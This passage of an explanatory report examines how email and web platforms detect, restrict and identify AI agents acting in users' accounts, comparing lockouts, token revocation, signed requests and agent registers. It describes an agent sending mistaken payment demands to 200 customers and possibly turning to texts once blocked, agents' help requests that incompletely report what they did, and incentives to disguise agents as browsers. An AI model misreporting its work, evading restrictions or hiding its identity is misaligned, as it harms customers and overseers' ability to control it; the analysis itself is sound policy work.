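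The company that made the agent also needs to hear about the incident, because it may be the only one that can fix the fault. When many accounts send unusual mail, Google may not know that they all use the same agent. The agent's maker may see many failed logins across its customers but not know what the mail said, so the two companies could find the common cause faster by sharing information. An OAuth token would help Google work out whom to contact, since it identifies the program that registered for it.

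In practice, contact between platforms and the people responsible for agents has been improvised. AISI itself contacted GitHub, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it before the public knew whose agents were responsible. When PyPI removed Claude Mythos 5's package, any notice to the account's registered address would have gone to a mailbox the agent had opened.

Most formal reporting goes to governments. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a separate EU code of practice has makers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Neither route is meant for telling an email company which agent is behind a burst of spam, or for telling the agent's maker that a customer has lost a mailbox because of its product. Nelson and colleagues mention industry centres where organisations voluntarily share information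 about threats. Such a centre could in principle also handle reports about agents.

Pustozerova and colleagues found no existing standard for reporting security incidents involving agents, and propose recording details such as the agent's level of autonomy, its tool use, and what it read from and wrote to memory. The experts also worried about leaks and about attacks on the reporting system. A useful report on Maria's case might contain the names of 200 customers and what they ordered, so the parties would need to decide what to remove before sharing it.

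The agent could write the first report if it has stopped to ask for help. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a language model judged 74% of agents' requests for help good enough for a person to act on at once. In nearly all the requests, the agent explained what was blocked and what it needed, but in 36% it gave an incomplete account of what it had already done or checked, which is what Maria most needs to know. A form with a field for the recipients of every message would be more useful to her than a general request to describe the problem.

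### Recovery

Restoring access is only part of recovery. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to fix the underlying cause, check restored systems before using them, confirm that everything works normally, and write up what happened. A provider can restore an account without knowing whether its holder has done any of this.

Some restrictions end automatically. After an account reaches Gmail's sending limit, Google lets it send again within 24 hours, whether or not anybody has fixed the agent. If Maria's agent had hit the limit at 02:50 and she hadn't noticed, it could have started again the following night. Google does show Workspace administrators which limit the user reached and when access will return, at least for Gmail's limit on server requests.

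When Microsoft blocks an account from sending email, an administrator has to lift the block. The administrator must first make sure the account is secure, and Microsoft recommends resetting the password and adding a second login step. This at least makes a person look at the account before it sends more mail. Sending normally resumes within an hour, or within 24 hours at most. But the instructions assume that someone has stolen the password, and a new password won't fix a faulty agent that the owner then reconnects.

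Maria has to appeal to get the account back. If she succeeds, her agent may regain access at the same moment, because its token may still work. Google's help page doesn't explain whether tokens survive a suspension. It would be safest to stop the agent before the appeal succeeds and to cancel its token before restarting it. The account may also come back too late for the urgent work. If the appeal takes three days, she will have had to identify the customers, refund them and apologise without the mailbox.

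### One night under three restrictions

Instead of disabling the account, Google could have blocked only outgoing mail, so that Maria could still read her messages, or revoked only the agent's token. The timeline below is hypothetical. The sending block follows the published rules for Gmail's sending limit. The token column is based on how OAuth works, not on a documented case, and assumes that the agent doesn't have Maria's password.

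| Time | Full lockout | Block on sending | Revocation of the agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Agent starts sending payment demands | Same | Same |
| 02:20 | Mail stops after 200 messages | Mail stops after 200 messages | Mail stops after 200 messages |
| 02:25 | Agent can't open the mailbox; may turn to texts | Agent reads replies but can't answer by email; may turn to texts | Agent can't open the mailbox; may turn to texts |
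| 07:00 | Maria can't sign in and may not suspect the agent | Maria sees the sent messages and the complaints | Maria sees the sent messages and the complaints |
| 07:15 | She looks for the cause and starts an appeal | She stops the agent | She stops the agent |
| 07:30 | She writes to customers from an unfamiliar address, if she can identify them | She knows whom to warn but must phone or use another address | She sends a correction from the shop's own address |
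| Next night | Access depends on the appeal | Sending resumes by itself | Account works normally, without the agent |

All three restrictions protect the same number of customers from the original email, but nearly all the differences in what happens afterwards favour the narrower ones. With the token revoked, Maria could stop the agent and correct the mistake within half an hour of waking. None of the three prevents the agent from sending texts between 02:25 and 07:15. She would need a limit or an alarm on the agent itself for that.

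The lockout makes more sense if the sender is a thief. Blocking only outgoing mail would still let the thief read Maria's messages and use the mailbox to reset her other passwords. Revoking the agent's token would not stop someone who had her password. Google may not know at 02:20 whether the sender is a thief or the agent, so it would be understandable for it to assume a thief.

Google has less reason to suspend the whole account when every harmful message came through one registered program's token. Revoking that token would stop the mail and still let Maria read the 200 messages and investigate. A dishonest operator could authorise the program again, so Google would also need to block sending until the account holder responded.

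## Would accounts and credentials made for agents end the conflict?

Accounts and credentials made for agents would end part of the conflict. A provider that can tell an agent from its user can stop the agent and leave the user's account open, as Google could have done by revoking the OAuth token of Maria's agent. But credentials cannot make a platform accept agents it doesn't want, and an operator who means harm can run agents without them.

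Most proposals involve tokens that record what a user has allowed, signatures on web requests, accounts sold for agents, or registers of agents and the people responsible for them.

### Tokens that name the user, the agent and the task

An ordinary OAuth token may have several agents behind it, as with Grok Bot's Gmail connection. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OAuth with three linked tokens:

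- The **user's ID token** comes from an identity provider such as Google and says who the user is. Sign in with Google already relies on tokens like this.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies one particular agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The **delegation token**, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

The user signs in to the identity provider and registers the agent there, a step the agent's maker could handle in the background. The user then signs the delegation token, and the agent presents it to a website, such as an airline's. The site checks with the identity provider that the tokens are genuine and compares the agent's request with what the user allowed. The delegation token can include an address where the site can check whether the user has revoked it.

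South and colleagues give an example of how a site could use information about an agent's limits. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's own credentials. The agent can read text but can't watch video, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and misses a specialist's recorded assessment. With information about this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the recording.

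Ordinary software can reliably enforce a permission that keeps an agent out of a folder, but not an instruction like "don't share anything sensitive". South and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the data and tools an agent can reach. A language model could draft these limits from the user's plain-English instructions, and the user could then approve them. Such limits would not have prevented the mistake in Maria's shop, where an agent that was allowed to write to customers misread a report.

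Later work has concentrated on payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes two protocols. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates" to tie the user's permission to the contents of a particular transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies agents to merchants. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a signed shopping cart doesn't prove that its contents match what the user asked for, and that the mandates work only at merchants that have adopted them.

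### One signed request from start to finish

Web Bot Auth has a narrower aim. Most agents that declare themselves do so by giving a name, which anyone can copy. The draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), replaces the name with a signature that a site can check. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

The agent's operator creates two matching keys. The agent signs with the private key, and the operator publishes the other on its website so that anyone can check the signature. In the draft's example, an agent wants a page from origin.example.com:

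1. The agent writes an ordinary request for the page and adds the address signer.example.com, where its operator publishes the public key.
2. It lists what the signature will cover, which here is the name of the site and the signer's address. It also adds a key identifier and a start and expiry time, about three hours apart.
3. It signs these details with the private key and sends the request.
4. The site looks for the public key among its stored copies. If it doesn't have the key, it fetches it from signer.example.com.
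5. The site checks the signature and the expiry time. It treats the request as verified, invalid or, if it could not obtain the key, unverified.
6. The site decides whether to serve the page, limit the agent or refuse it.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone holding a key published at that address, but not that the agent is harmless or that a user authorised it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate standard. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a simple script can use an agent's identity, so the signature doesn't show that a language model is involved.

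The draft has no way to revoke a key at once. An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from the website, but other sites may accept it until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day in one of the draft's examples. A site can block the signer immediately, but if one company signs for all its customers' agents, this blocks all of those agents.

A mail provider could be more precise because it also knows which account each session belongs to. As long as the agent kept signing its requests, the provider could refuse them in Maria's account and still accept requests from her own browser.

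### Accounts sold for agents

If Maria's agent had used its own mailbox from a company like AgentMail, a suspension at 02:20 would have left hers working, and she could have warned customers from the shop's usual address. This is similar to a GitHub machine account, except that the mailbox company expects its customers to be programs.

A separate mailbox doesn't help an agent that has to work in accounts its user already has, such as a bank account or a Facebook page. Other services may also distrust addresses from a company that serves only agents. And one customer's behaviour can affect the company's other customers, as AgentMail's August outage showed.

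Some companies sell identities that agents can use on other sites. AgentLair's *Web Bot Auth* describes a service that gives every registered agent its own signing key. A site could then block one misbehaving agent without blocking the company's other customers. This is the seller's own description, and it doesn't show how many sites accept the credentials.

### Registers of agents and the people responsible

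Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register that ties every agent to one or more identified people or companies. Each entry would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check the agent's actions against those terms as they happen. Revoking the agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch".

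A register would give a provider someone to contact, which it often lacks when an agent opens an account by itself. But Blycha and colleagues list the register's governance, security and practical testing as open questions. They also acknowledge agents outside the scheme as a limit. The plan is aimed mainly at organisations, and someone with one hobby agent might find registration burdensome.

| Credential | What the provider learns | Who can revoke it | Can the provider stop one agent and spare its user? |
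|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation token | The user, the agent and the permitted acts | The user; the provider can also refuse it | Yes |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Which operator's key signed the request | The operator, with a delay; the site can block the signer at once | Yes, if the agent has its own key or the provider also knows the account |
| Agent's own mailbox | The customer who holds it | The customer or the mail company | Yes |
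| Entry in a register | The person or company responsible | The responsible person or the register, depending on its rules | Yes, if the provider checks the register |

### How do websites treat agents that declare themselves?

All these credentials depend on agents being willing to identify themselves. The best evidence on how websites respond when they do comes from *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026). The researchers requested the same page repeatedly within a minute or two, as the Chrome browser and under 15 other identities, changing almost nothing except the name the visitor gave. Each round included three requests as Chrome to show how much the page varied by itself, and the researchers counted a refusal only if all three got through.

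They started with the 10,000 most popular web domains on 18 October 2026 and got usable results for 4,705 sites.

| Name the visitor gave | Share of sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Chrome (control) | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| Three crawlers that collect AI training data | 25.3% to 27.8% |

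The three names ending in "User" belong to programs that fetch a page because a person asked for it. About one site in five refused them, and 88% of these refusals came from sites whose robots.txt file did not forbid the visit. Of the sites that did forbid such a program, 62% served it anyway. A site's published rules are therefore a poor guide to whether an operator's agent will get in.

Refusals were less common on smaller sites. In a sample of 2,047 sites outside the top 10,000, between 7.8% and 10.9% refused these programs.

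#### What users are told

When a site refuses an agent, the refusal can affect a user who never sees it. Chen and colleagues gave six open models either the page a browser received or the one the declared agent received, and asked for a summary and an answer to a question about the site. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information from the two versions. It found such a difference 83 to 100 percentage points more often with refused pages than with two browser copies of the same page.

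The test included only 38 refused pages, but the effect is large enough that a bigger sample would probably confirm it. The measure doesn't appear to distinguish a wrong answer from "I couldn't open the page", since both would differ from a proper summary. Saying the page couldn't be opened is much less harmful, because the user can then open it themselves.

Fewer sites let the agent in but showed it something different. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites did this to visitors using the AI names, often for innocent technical reasons. One major news publisher served AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which people using browsers did not get. A user who asked an agent about that page could have received advertising in the answer without knowing where it came from.

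#### How far does the one-in-five figure apply?

The researchers' program only imitated ChatGPT or Claude, and its requests came from addresses those companies don't use, so many sites may have been rejecting it as an impostor. To check, Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real fetcher request 180 pages that sites had refused to give the imitation, and it received 77% of them. The headline figure therefore greatly understates how often a large company's agent gets in.

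Chen and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that sites rarely refuse declared agents from such companies but often refuse everyone else's. An honest agent from a small developer would give its own name, so it would be more like the unknown research bot, which about one site in 18 refused. Refusals could rise once the name becomes well known. They are also more common for developers who leave a standard automation tool's name in place, since 18.6% of sites refused a browser that identified itself as Chrome's automated version.

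The study covered public pages and involved no logins, so it can't show how Gmail or Facebook would treat a declared agent in a user's account.

### Why declaring often doesn't pay

When the researchers' program presented itself as a browser instead of giving an AI name, 61% of the refusals disappeared. Developers who want their agents to complete tasks therefore have an incentive not to identify them as AI. Perplexity faced a similar incentive when Amazon asked it to identify its shopping agents.

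Keeping quiet is also risky, mostly for the user, whose account the provider may suspend. An example with invented numbers shows what a site could change. Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks worth $1 each, and losing the account would cost the user $500.

| | Tasks completed | Chance of losing the account | Value after expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared agent | 98 | 2% | $88 |
| Declared agent | 80 | 0% | $80 |
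| Declared agent, fewer refusals | 95 | 0% | $95 |
| Undeclared agent, stricter detection | 98 | 5% | $73 |

A site can make declaring an agent worthwhile by refusing fewer declared agents or by catching more undeclared ones. Stricter detection would also flag more human users by mistake, so it is better to start by admitting more declared agents.

The zero in the table depends on a promise that if a declared agent misbehaves, the site will cut off the agent and leave the user's account alone. Without that promise, declaring an agent could help the site find accounts to suspend. Google's December terms for one product, Antigravity, contain a promise of this kind. A site would also have to publish which agents it admits and on what conditions, so that a developer knows the benefits before declaring.

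Some sites already offer practical benefits to agents that sign their requests. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, a repost of an Amazon announcement, explains that signed requests from Amazon's AgentCore Browser can skip CAPTCHAs on sites that allow verified bots. According to CHEQ, a security vendor, Shopify announced in May 2026 that signed agents could qualify for higher rate limits.

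### Would users lose their anonymity?

A person can read most websites without saying who they are. If agents must identify their users, people could lose that anonymity when they have an agent read for them. South and colleagues also warn that an identity provider such as Google could see every service where a user's agent presents its tokens, and build a detailed profile of the user.

Some proposals would limit the exposure. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a person could visit anonymously, the agent should by default show only that someone has authorised it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a request format in which the agent gives its own name but can list its user as anonymous. The identity provider can also give each site a different pseudonym for the same user, so that sites can't easily compare records. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to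 an individual.

The objection is weaker for consumer accounts, because Google already knows whose mailbox an agent is using. It would newly learn that the person uses an agent and which company's agent it is. That could still be sensitive if the account provider sells a competing agent.

Anonymity also makes repeat abuse harder to stop. A site can block an anonymous token, but the same person may return with another. Giving each user a lasting pseudonym on each site seems a reasonable compromise, since the site could recognise a returning offender without learning their name.

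### Who decides which agents get in?

Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai served 49% of the sites in the cloaking study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. A change to their default rules could shut an agent out of thousands of sites whose owners never considered whether to admit it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns of a "two-tiered web" that admits known agents and restricts anonymous ones.

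Meunier and Major's design answers part of this concern. Any developer can publish a key on an ordinary website, without joining a register or buying a block of internet addresses. The draft also gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests as suspicious. But a signature from an unknown developer proves only that the same party has come back, and an open design can't prevent a site from admitting only the agents it has approved.

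#### The case for shared rules

Pattison and colleagues therefore want rules that bind both sides. Users entitled to a service should normally be able to delegate their access to an agent. Agents should identify themselves and show that someone has authorised them, and platforms should disclose what they block and why. A platform could still restrict agents in response to a concrete risk, but only if the restriction reduces that risk, no milder measure would work, and the restriction does no more harm than good.

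These rules would let platforms restrict agents because of server load, fraud, safety or other people's privacy, or to protect some spaces meant for humans. Platforms could not restrict agents to lock in customers or to protect their own agents from competition. Meta would then have to make Muse identify itself to Amazon, and Amazon would need a better reason to refuse it than a general preference for human shoppers.

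This addresses the incentive problem more directly than a credential can, since an honest agent would get something in return for declaring itself. But it is hard to decide which restrictions are proportionate. Google, for example, had a plausible cost-based reason to bar OpenClaw users from using a flat-fee subscription, but a usage limit might have been enough.

Platforms have a stronger argument about money than Pattison and colleagues allow. They argue that a platform may stop a customer from lending an account to a friend because the friend might otherwise pay, whereas an agent would never become a customer. But an agent can use far more of a service than its owner would, as the OpenClaw users' agents did. Pattison and colleagues also compare agents with ad blockers, which the law allows. However, a website may turn away visitors who block its ads, so the comparison doesn't establish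 a right of access.

There is also no obvious body to enforce the rules. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, which might include a platform that secretly degrades access for agents. Pattison and colleagues concede that the commission's powers here are narrow, and they look mainly to new legislation. They note that Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a related bill, the AI AGENT Act, on 29 June 2026.

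### What about agents that never declare themselves?

Wang and colleagues, who built the FP-Agent classifier, object that all such schemes are voluntary, so malicious operators can choose not to identify themselves. Meunier and Major accept this and say their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one signing address and set up another.

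Honest agents would still help by declaring themselves, because fewer innocent accounts would then look suspicious. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million accounts, the detector wrongly flagged 39,600 accounts run by authorised agents, and about 34% of all suspensions were wrong. If 90% of those agents declared themselves and the service stopped flagging them, the number of wrongly flagged agent accounts would fall to 3,960, and about 13% of all suspensions would be wrong.

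Exempting agents with their own credentials from anti-abuse enforcement would work only if abusers couldn't get the same exemption. A thief who has a victim's password might connect a well-known agent to the mailbox, and its requests would carry a valid signature. Even a delegation token might not help if the thief could sign in to the identity provider and issue one. Google's practice of asking for further proof of identity before a user connects an app would matter more in such a system, because a mistake at that step would make everything the thief's agent does look authorised.

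Providers would therefore still need to check what declared agents do, for instance by scanning their uploads for malware as PyPI does.

### Adoption by late 2026

Companies began using Web Bot Auth before it was a standard. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a vendor's guide, reports that OpenAI signs its agents' requests, that Amazon's AgentCore Browser signs requests by default, and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. Lumar still rated the method as niche on the open web in August 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted the first working-group draft of Web Bot Auth in September, and the details may still change.

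Google has been more cautious. Its guide, *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, describes tests with some AI agents that run on Google's infrastructure. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026) reported the new guide on 5 May. TechWyse, a marketing agency, relays Google's advice that sites keep using older checks, such as network addresses, while Google gradually introduces signatures. CHEQ says Google began using signatures to identify its own bots and crawlers in June.

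In payments, Akamai says Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay have the same goal as Web Bot Auth. These schemes help an agent visit a website or pay a merchant, but they don't settle whether it may work in a person's Gmail, Facebook or X account. From February 2027, Google will require agents to reach Gmail data through its servers, which will at least create an official route for mail, on Google's terms.

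Amazon's cloud business offers developers a browser that signs agents' requests so that other websites will trust them. But Amazon blocks Meta's agent, Muse, from its own shop, objecting that Muse doesn't identify itself. Amazon has not promised to admit Muse if Meta starts signing its requests.
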